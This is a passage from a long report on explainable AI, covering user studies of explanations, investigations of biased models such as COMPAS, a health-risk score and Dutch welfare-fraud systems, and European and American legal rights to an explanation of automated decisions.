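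If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations will be least useful in the decisions where people most want them. A bank cannot find out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid their loans, and a judge who denies bail cannot find out whether the defendant would have reoffended.

### Explanations that readers can check

Unlike weights and heatmaps, explanations from language models usually argue for an answer. A good argument can help the reader solve the problem even if it does not report how the model reached the answer, so a better decision does not show that the reader understood the model. An argument can also make the reader more confident without improving the decision. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) revealed an AI system's prediction and its explanation in separate stages to tell these effects apart. It concludes that how well AI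 support works depends on the task.

In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) ran an experiment in which 4,302 people classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal. People who saw explained predictions performed better. They had the full report and could compare it with the explanation. Explanations may well work best when they point to something the reader can check, which a heatmap over a collarbone does not do for most clinicians.

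*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes the realistic user of a language model as someone who knows enough to follow an explanation but not enough to verify the answer. Such a person may be unable to tell a sound argument from a plausible but mistaken one. The paper tests whether giving users two explanations makes them more critical. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tests a different method on people checking facts, in which the model explains how the evidence affects its uncertainty instead of defending its verdict. Both methods give readers a reason to doubt the answer, which the usual explanation omits.

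### Trust and the decision to appeal

A doctor or loan officer may use an explanation to improve a decision, but the person subject to the decision wants to know whether to accept it. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), one group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none.

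Explanations raised participants' confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Participants who received explanations also thought the process fairer, and feeling respected by the court accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust.

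The researchers present this as good news for courts, and it may be good for litigants too. Appeals take time and money, so someone who has lost fairly is better off knowing it. Respect also matters in itself. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons for letting litigants contest a ruling, to correct errors and to respect their dignity. An explanation might respect their dignity even if the ruling stands.

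But an explanation serves litigants' interest in correcting errors only if the appeals it discourages are those against correct rulings. Suppose that 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, and that half of each group would appeal. If explanations reduce this to 40 per cent in both groups, 90 people avoid a pointless appeal and 10 give up a justified one. A helpful explanation would make the 100 more likely to appeal and the 900 less likely. The reported results compare explained rulings with unexplained ones but don't separate correct rulings from mistaken ones, so we can't tell from them whether the explanations helped people or simply pacified them.

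There is some reason to suspect the latter. A general account of how the AI works contains nothing about the litigant's own case, so she cannot use it to judge whether the court got her case wrong. Yet it reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the recommendation did. A court could presumably get much the same effect with an unfaithful explanation if it sounded respectful. On Vredenburgh's view, people have a right to explanation partly so that they can hold institutions to account, so fewer appeals would be a poor measure of success.

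The experiment also has narrower limits, because participants only imagined losing a case and people do not always do what they intend. Even with an explanation, the average participant was slightly more inclined to appeal than not.

### What the public prefers

Whether people prioritize accuracy or explanation depends on the decision. Abgrall and colleagues report a study in which members of the public put accuracy first in medical cases, such as diagnosing a stroke. Participants gave explanation more weight in other fields, such as criminal justice, because they thought it would ensure fairness and transparency.

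That pattern makes sense, because a stroke patient and her doctor want the same thing and a wrong diagnosis will often become apparent, whereas a defendant faces an institution that may be wrong about him and never find out.

Surveys like this are evidence of what people would accept, but they don't establish that explanations give people what they want. Someone who gives up accuracy to make sentencing fairer relies on explanations to reveal unfair treatment, and Jabbour's clinicians mostly failed to benefit from explanations that pointed to such treatment. The question also assumes that people must choose between accuracy and explanation. For decisions based on tables of data, an interpretable model may be just as accurate, and people might answer differently if they knew that.

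### From online tasks to professional work

Most of this evidence comes from short sessions. Participants in the studies that Berger and colleagues examined typically attended one session, without practice, and judged a median of 30 cases. Bansal's workers spent an average of 13 minutes on the reviews. A professional may use the same model for years, learn where it fails, hear about its mistakes from colleagues and answer for the consequences. She also has less time for each explanation on a busy day. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, cites studies in which explanations slowed people down or increased their mental effort, and these effects add up over thousands of cases.

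Models in online tasks also tend to make many errors, because researchers need enough of them to measure. Bansal's model misjudged 8 of 50 reviews. If a hospital's model were wrong once in 500 scans, a radiologist might go weeks without seeing an error, and she might stop paying attention to an explanation that had helped her in a short experiment.

Expertise offers some protection against wrong advice, but not enough to dismiss the results from laypeople. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced. The review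 cautions against applying these figures directly to practice because the system was simulated.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* studied doctors in a more realistic setting. In a simulated intensive care unit, they examined a mannequin and the patient's data and prescribed treatment for six cases of sepsis while a researcher played the nurse. An AI recommended treatments, some of them unsafe. Unlike people reading a vignette online, the doctors could look for evidence against a recommendation before acting on it. But six simulated patients are too few to show whether a doctor who works with a model for a year learns its weaknesses or stops checking it. A hospital could test this by giving explanations to randomly chosen departments and comparing how many of the model's errors each department catches over the following months.

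## Investigations of faulty systems and how the faults were found

Hospitals, courts, banks and city governments have used faulty models on large numbers of people. The way investigators found the faults helps show whether they needed to explain the model. The main alternative to explaining the model is an outcome audit, which compares its outputs for different groups with what later happened to those people.

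### A health-risk score that predicted costs

Many American health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because this help is expensive, they use commercial software to predict who needs it most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used tool at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored in the top 3 per cent and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45 per cent.

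The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

The fault lay in the target, the quantity that developers train a model to predict. This model predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, and did so about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder for some Black patients to get care, and that discrimination and distrust of doctors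 may also contribute. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

To estimate how many Black patients had missed out, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The manufacturer then confirmed the bias in data on about 3.7 million patients, among whom Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost, but not the inputs or training process, cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

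To find and correct the fault, the investigators needed the model's target and the patients' health records, but not an explanation of the model's workings. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that outsiders without this information can measure a disparity but only guess at its cause. A feature attribution might have raised suspicion by showing that past spending mattered a great deal, but past spending is a sensible input for predicting future spending. A fully interpretable model of cost would have had the same bias.

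Human oversight did little to increase the share of Black patients enrolled. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9 per cent.

The same mistake can occur wherever the quantity that matters is hard to measure. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) imagines an employer that defines good workers as those who are rarely late. If immigrants tend to live further from work and arrive late more often, a model trained on this definition will rate them lower even if they do the job better.

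### Unequal errors in COMPAS

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* was written with less access. ProPublica did not know the formula, but obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. It matched these scores with later arrests by name and date of birth, and a check of 400 cases suggested that about 4 per cent of the matches were wrong. The table covers the defendants ProPublica could follow for two years, and counts a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest.

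| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share rearrested | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not rearrested, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rearrested, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica saw the second and third rows as evidence of racial bias. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, disputed the analysis. Defenders of the score point to the last row, which suggests that a medium or high score means much the same for both groups.

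When the groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect score can't satisfy both sides. Let *p* be a group's rearrest rate, *v* the share of people with a medium or high score who are rearrested, and *m* the share of rearrested people whom the score rated low. Then the share of people wrongly rated medium or high, among those not rearrested, is

[*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*] × (1 − *m*).

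For Black defendants, the formula gives 45 per cent. If *v* and *m* were the same for White defendants, at 63 and 28 per cent, it would give 27 per cent, because their rearrest rate is only 39 per cent. A score could therefore be equally trustworthy for both groups and miss the same share of reoffenders in each, yet still wrongly flag Black defendants far more often.

Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and no explanation of the model could settle that. An explanation also could not show whether arrests measure crime equally well in both groups, which affects how to read the table.

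Secrecy did matter for other questions. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* objected that neither defendants nor the public could see what might be causing the disparity. Its reporters tried to adjust for age, criminal record and later arrests, and estimated that Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely than White defendants to get a medium or high score. But *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* used public data to infer parts of the formula, and disputed some of ProPublica's claims about it. The score did not seem to vary linearly with age, although its maker had said it did, and once the analysis allowed for this, the score did not necessarily depend on race. Publishing the formula would have resolved the disagreement.

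The same work concluded that officials may often miscalculate COMPAS scores. A defendant can't learn from average error rates whether his own score is wrong. He would need to see his answers and redo the calculation, which would have been easy with the short public rule list that predicts about as well as COMPAS.

### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. Other customers made similar complaints, and the New York State Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry, which it describes in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

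The regulator reviewed several thousand pages of records from Apple and from Goldman Sachs, the bank that set the limits. It also ran a statistical analysis of nearly 400,000 applications from New York. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and the regulator found no unlawful discrimination. Its report describes examining data, policies and documents, but not the model's code.

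The bank could give the regulator reasons for its decision on each complainant, such as debts or missed payments. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit histories, for example because only one was on the mortgage. Customers had not heard these reasons because the law required the bank to explain refusals but not low credit limits. The regulator criticised the bank for this lack of transparency and for making customers wait six months before they could appeal. The statistical test did not require explanations, but giving them to customers could have kept many from suspecting discrimination.

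They also helped people seek recourse. In 2020 the companies began sending some rejected applicants step-by-step instructions and guaranteed approval to those who completed the steps. More than 70,000 people enrolled, and nearly 5,000 had been approved by the time of the report.

The regulator's finding of no discrimination depends on which characteristics it held equal. The health-risk algorithm would have passed a similar test, because Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. A woman whose husband alone signed the mortgage may have a thinner credit history, and comparing her with men whose histories are equally thin hides that disadvantage. The regulator acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination.

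### Two Dutch welfare models

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year, the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients, sometimes by searching their homes.

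*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how journalists obtained the code and eventually the model. The city refused to release the training data but had accidentally included it in the source code of some charts.

The journalists made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and ran the model on both. It flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. In a similar test, it flagged people with poor Dutch more than twice as often as people with good Dutch. The share of parents among those flagged was almost 1.7 times their share of the data, but when the journalists changed only whether people had a child, the factor fell to 1.09, so most of the disparity for parents came from other characteristics that parents tend to share. The journalists could not have learned this from group totals alone, so an explanation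 of what the model responded to was helpful, even though nobody traced its calculations through all 500 trees.

However, the journalists did not know which people in the data had committed fraud. They could show that the model gave women higher scores, but not that it was wrong about women more often.

Other faults were visible without running the model. Age was its most important input, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample. The inputs also included about 20 language variables, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination. The city had written a program to check whether some groups were over-represented among those flagged, but confirmed that it had not used the program.

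Government-backed auditors found problems before the journalists did. Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city paused the model in 2021 after the auditors warned that some of its data could produce biased results and that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them. The city says its own tests had found bias that it could not remove.

Amsterdam tried to do better with an interpretable model closely related to the GA2M that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. Its 15 inputs did not include gender or ethnic background. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city tested the model on recent applications and had investigators check the ones it flagged. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones.

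The city gave past cases different weights and retrained the model, which removed most of this disparity. But when officials used the new version on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The city abandoned it that November. Checking outcomes revealed both the original bias and its reversal, neither of which was apparent from the model's readable form.

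Amsterdam also faced the conflict between definitions of fairness seen in the dispute over COMPAS. By one measure, the original model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, because it flagged 44 per cent of those who had done nothing to warrant investigation, compared with 26 per cent of such Dutch applicants. By another, it was unfair to Dutch applicants, because 40 per cent of those it flagged had done nothing to warrant investigation, compared with 33 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged.

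### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, researchers reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, trained similar networks, so they had full access to the models and images. Developers had often taken X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of other patients from another. A network could therefore score well by recognising which collection an image came from.

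When DeGrave and colleagues tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals, accuracy fell sharply. They then looked for the cause using heatmaps and software that altered an X-ray until the diagnosis changed. Both methods suggested that the networks relied partly on irrelevant features, such as text markers near the edge of the image.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing at a new hospital may not expose a shortcut, because the same shortcut can work there too. They conclude that developers should have to explain such models before doctors use them. Of the cases here, this one best supports using explanations to search for unknown faults. But it does not quite establish that explanations are necessary, because covering the lungs in every image and checking whether a network still detected COVID-19 would also have revealed that something was wrong. Since heatmaps can mislead,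 an investigator should confirm what they suggest, for instance by moving a marker from one X-ray to another and running the network again.

### Lending and hiring in 2025

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). No court ruled on the allegations. Earnest had used automated models since 2014, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). The attorney general alleged that Earnest had trained the models on arbitrary human decisions and had failed to test them for unequal effects on different groups.

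One of Earnest's models used the average default rate at each applicant's college. Two applicants with identical finances could get different loan terms because students at their colleges had defaulted at different rates. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Anyone who saw the list of inputs could have suspected this, and approval figures by race could have confirmed it. Earnest agreed to stop using the variable.

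The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had sent applicants inaccurate reasons for refusing them. An outcome audit would miss this fault, because the decisions could be fair even if the stated reasons were false. To detect it, someone has to compare the stated reasons with what produced the decision.

Outcome audits can replace explanations only if someone carries them out, and the main recent evidence on hiring concerns how well such audits are enforced. Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to get a bias audit before using AI to screen candidates. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff examined 32 companies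 and found 17 possible violations, while the city agency had found one. A summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, and that applicants often did not know it was being used. The comptroller did not test any hiring model, so the figures do not show how many were biased.

### What investigators could learn from their access

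The table compares the cases for which the investigators' access is known.

| Case | Access | Main evidence | Role of explaining the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Scores and later arrests | Error rates by race | Irrelevant to the choice of fairness definition; needed to check individual scores |
| Health-risk score | Inputs, scores, target and health records | Illness at equal scores | Not needed |
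| Apple Card | Application data, documents and the bank's reasons | Results for similar applicants | Not needed for the statistical test; helpful to customers |
| Amsterdam | Code and outcome totals for each group | Wrongly flagged people in each group | Model already readable, but bias not apparent |
| Rotterdam | Code, model and inputs, but no fraud outcomes | Runs on altered records | Helpful in separating related characteristics |
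| COVID-19 X-rays | Models and images | Tests at other hospitals, heatmaps and altered images | Helpful in finding the cause |

ProPublica could calculate error rates because it knew who had been rearrested, but without the formula it could not test how changing one characteristic affected the result. The journalists in Rotterdam had the whole model and could run that test, but they could not calculate error rates. An auditor who wants to know both whether a model makes unequal errors and which inputs contribute to them needs outcomes as well as the ability to run the model.

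Neither kind of access makes up for poor records of what happened. Amsterdam's training data came from past investigations, and caseworkers may have wrongly judged some groups more suspicious than others. An outcome audit that treated those judgements as correct could approve a model because it reproduced their prejudice. Outcome audits are also unreliable for groups as small as the 52 young people in Rotterdam's data.

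### Faults that nobody has found

These cases are not a random sample of faulty models. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 requests for information in a dozen countries, and only Rotterdam released so much. The newsroom chose Rotterdam because of that disclosure, not because its system was unusual. Cities that refused may have had worse models that the public doesn't know about.

Who complains also affects which faults come to light. One of Apple's founders was among the first people to complain about the Apple Card, and most complainants had good access to credit elsewhere. Someone who is used to refusals may not suspect a fault, and Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that opacity makes it hard for people to tell whether they have suffered discrimination. Official priorities also affect which faults are found. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged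 Against Student Loan Company* describes the Earnest case as an example of states acting while the federal government scales back enforcement.

This selection probably makes explanations look less necessary than they are. Investigators could rarely examine the models, so they mostly found faults that are visible from outside, such as differences between large groups with recorded outcomes. A fault that affects few people, or appears only in rare circumstances, could go unnoticed for years. Counting known cases therefore cannot show what share of all faults an outcome audit would catch. To measure that, researchers would have to plant faults in models, give some auditors only outcome data and others explanations as well, and compare how many faults each group finds. They have begun similar experiments in audits of language models' internals.

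## What laws and courts require

Rotterdam's welfare recipients learned how the city's model treated them from journalists, who got some of their evidence through a mistake by the city. Some people can demand an explanation themselves. In the European Union, they rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It bars organisations from using automated processing alone to make decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, unless the person consents, a contract makes it necessary or a law permits it. Anyone subject to such a decision may ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person may also have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

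The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble, not in its binding articles, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether the right existed. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), both about credit scores, largely settled the question.

### When a score counts as a decision

The first ruling, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), arose after a lender received negative information about a German woman from SCHUFA, a company that sells credit scores, and refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions.

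If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank generally doesn't have the information needed to explain it. The CJEU prevented this by holding that calculating a score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refuse almost every applicant whose score is too low.

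The ruling therefore puts the duty to explain on the company that has the model. It doesn't specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply, so a bank whose loan officers often approve people with poor scores might fall outside it.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), arose after a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified as CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment and concluded that she could not be relied on to pay. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

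The agency had given CK only a score and a statement that certain social and demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court held that this did not enable her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The agency provided nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged the City's decision in court.

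The Vienna court that heard this second case also noticed that the score CK had received showed very good credit standing, while the assessment sent to the phone company had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. The explanation seemed to describe a different calculation from the one used to deny her the contract.

The court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum the agency should disclose:

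- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after her score, so she could check its explanation. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

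### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must describe concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used.

Sending CK the formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A complete record of a computation therefore does not count as an explanation, and philosophers reject it for much the same reason. The owner of a model must explain it even if it is complex.

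The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. If the agency used two calculations, it must explain how it obtained the result it sent to the phone company and why that result differed from the one it gave CK. A plausible account of some other calculation would not meet this requirement, nor would the respectable but possibly unfaithful justifications that Babic and colleagues would accept.

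In the CJEU's view, the main purpose of this right is to help people use their rights to give their side and challenge the decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Vredenburgh's argument from accountability has a similar structure.

The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, but a single counterfactual may not satisfy the rest of the judgment. If an agency tells an applicant that she would have got the contract had she lived in another district, she learns that her address counted, but not whether her age and sex did too. Showing how the result changes as each piece of her data varies would come closer to the requirement. An agency could do this for an opaque model by running it repeatedly, so the ruling does not amount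 to a ban on such models.

CK has a separate right to see the data the agency holds about her and to check that they are correct. She needs this right because a counterfactual can easily fail to reveal a clerk's typing error, as the formal results show. She has less help in checking the explanation itself. The Vienna court asked whether she must receive enough information to verify that the agency really based its decision on what it told her. The CJEU required a true account but did not adopt the expert's list of other people's scores, or any other test she could run herself. To find out whether the account is true, she may need a court or the data protection authority, which can demand information from the agency.

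### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general rule. A company that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

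The company therefore no longer decides alone what counts as secret. The compromise also lets someone check a model without the model being made public, though a judge would probably need an expert like the one in Vienna. But the process is slow, and few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for as long as CK, who was still trying to enforce her 2019 judgment when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

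### European rules on credit and high-risk systems

The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions and those that depend heavily on an automated score. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. A bank therefore cannot avoid it by having a loan officer approve the result.

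The applicant can ask the bank for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and have a person review both the assessment and the decision. Together, these rights are well suited to contesting a decision, because she can respond to the explanation and someone can act on her response. The directive also bars lenders from using social network data or sensitive data, such as health records, in the assessment. An applicant who learns which data the bank used could recognise a breach of that ban without understanding the model.

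The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. Article 86, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86*, applies when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The listed fields include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. A person who thinks the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that used the system, not its developer, to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

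This requirement covers the whole decision, including what people contributed. An employer might explain that software ranked 200 applicants, that a manager read the top 20 applications, and that the ranking relied mainly on years of experience. The employer could give most of this explanation without knowing how the model works internally. A rejected applicant ranked 150th would learn that no human had read her application, which may give her a better reason to complain than any list of the model's weights.

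AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that the new right in Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. After the SCHUFA ruling, this leaves mostly decisions that a system influences but does not determine. There may be many of these, particularly in hiring.

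It is not entirely clear when Article 86 takes effect. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), an Austrian government manual for consumers, gives the date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, however, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk and the main duties of their developers and users. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

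*Digital Omnibus on AI* does not list Article 86 among the amended provisions. The European Commission's *Article 86* places the right to an explanation in the chapter on enforcement and remedies, separate from the delayed classification rules. Under the amended timetable in *Article 113*, that chapter has applied since August 2026. A rejected applicant could therefore claim an explanation now, since the Act already lists hiring systems as high-risk. This reading fits the wording of the timetable better. An employer could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, which fits the reasons for the delay better.

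From December 2027, the postponed rules will also require developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and must remain aware that they may rely on it too much. This oversight depends on staff noticing mistakes when they have the right information. The experiment with clinicians and biased models gives reason to doubt that they will, since heatmaps that pointed to the fault did little to prevent wrong diagnoses.

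### American refusal letters

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Telling her that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. According to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

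The lender must give its real reasons for denying a loan, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repayment. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, the commentary allows the lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. So under these rules, a good explanation is a short, accurate list of factors, which is close to a feature attribution without the numbers.

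Like feature attributions, these lists depend on a choice of comparison. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for a points score. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below applicants who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose an applicant and the two comparison groups have these points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
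|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 18 | 19 |
| Savings | 10 | 14 | 22 |

The applicant scored 6 points lower on income and 4 lower on savings than those who just passed, so by that comparison income is the main reason for her rejection. Compared with all applicants, she scored 7 points lower on income and 12 lower on savings, which makes savings the main reason. A letter giving either reason would be lawful, but the first comparison is more useful for recourse because it concerns people who were close to the pass mark.

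A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so a lender that uses one needs another way to find the reasons for its decisions. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, published a circular stating that the duty to give specific and accurate reasons applies to complex algorithms too. A lender may not use a model that is too opaque for it to give such reasons. The circular allowed for post-hoc explanations but warned that they are approximations, and that the lender must be able to validate their accuracy. A second circular in 2023 said that lenders may not pick the closest reason from the regulator's sample form if it does not reflect the actual reason for the decision.

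The circulars interpret a duty that comes from the Act and Regulation B, so lenders that use complex models must give applicants accurate reasons even if the regulator withdraws its circulars. The regulator's attitude does affect how often anyone enforces the duty. States can act too, as Massachusetts did when it alleged that Earnest had sent applicants inaccurate reasons.

A separate federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps applicants contest a refusal based on a credit report. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute its contents. Like the GDPR's right to see one's data, this gives applicants a direct way to find an incorrect record.

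The rules for decisions about individuals make different assumptions about what a good explanation contains:

| Rule | Decisions covered | What a good explanation contains | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Fully automated, or strongly based on an automated score | The procedure and principles actually applied, and which data | Contesting |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Consumer credit assessments involving automated processing | The logic, the risks and the effect on the decision | Contesting, with human review |
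| AI Act, Article 86 | Those using the output of a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Contesting |
| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Any use of such a system | Information that lets staff interpret its output | Oversight |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit | The main factors that counted against the applicant | Contesting, and some recourse |

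None of these rules requires a lender to tell a refused applicant what to change. Apple and Goldman Sachs went further by offering some applicants a guaranteed route to approval.

### Whether technical explanations pass the legal tests

The CJEU requires explanations that let people contest decisions effectively. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the standard explanation methods cannot supply sufficient grounds for overturning a decision. If that is right, and "effectively" means with a real prospect of winning, these methods would not meet the court's requirement.

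Many legal scholars are more optimistic. Freiesleben and colleagues cite several who think explanation methods let people contest decisions, and single out Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas for the most detailed account. Selbst and Barocas argued in 2018 that an explanation helps when people combine it with their own intuitions about what should matter. The applicant whom a decision tree would have approved for a slightly larger loan could use such an intuition to object. Wachter and colleagues also proposed counterfactuals partly to meet the GDPR's requirements, and the CJEU's remark about varying the data gives their proposal some support.

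The disagreement is partly about what the explanation has to achieve. The CJEU requires that people understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it, which is a lower standard than giving them proof that the decision was wrong. An accurate and sufficiently full set of counterfactuals could meet that standard. LIME and similar methods face a different legal problem, because a simple model that only approximates the original may not describe the procedure "actually applied". A company that relied on such a method would need evidence that the approximation was accurate for the person concerned.

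Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that people already have some legal rights to the evidence that would justify reversing a decision. The GDPR covers two of their three kinds of evidence well. The right to see one's data helps people find incorrect values, and the right to express one's point of view lets them present facts the model ignored. The third kind is evidence of predictive multiplicity, which shows that other models the company could have used would have approved the applicant. A right to this evidence is harder to find, because a duty to explain the procedure the company applied does not obviously extend to those other models.

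Most disputes will never reach a court. Because Freiesleben and colleagues expect people and companies to settle them by negotiation, they hold decision-makers to their own standards. An imperfect explanation may be more persuasive in a negotiation than before a judge, especially if it embarrasses the company.

### When the firm that must explain lacks the evidence

A legal duty to explain achieves little if the company cannot reconstruct what happened. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), an analysis published by the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, Jankov and Piernot report that the organisation with the duty often doesn't hold the evidence. The record of a single decision may be split among the company using the system, its software supplier, a cloud provider and the developer of the underlying model.

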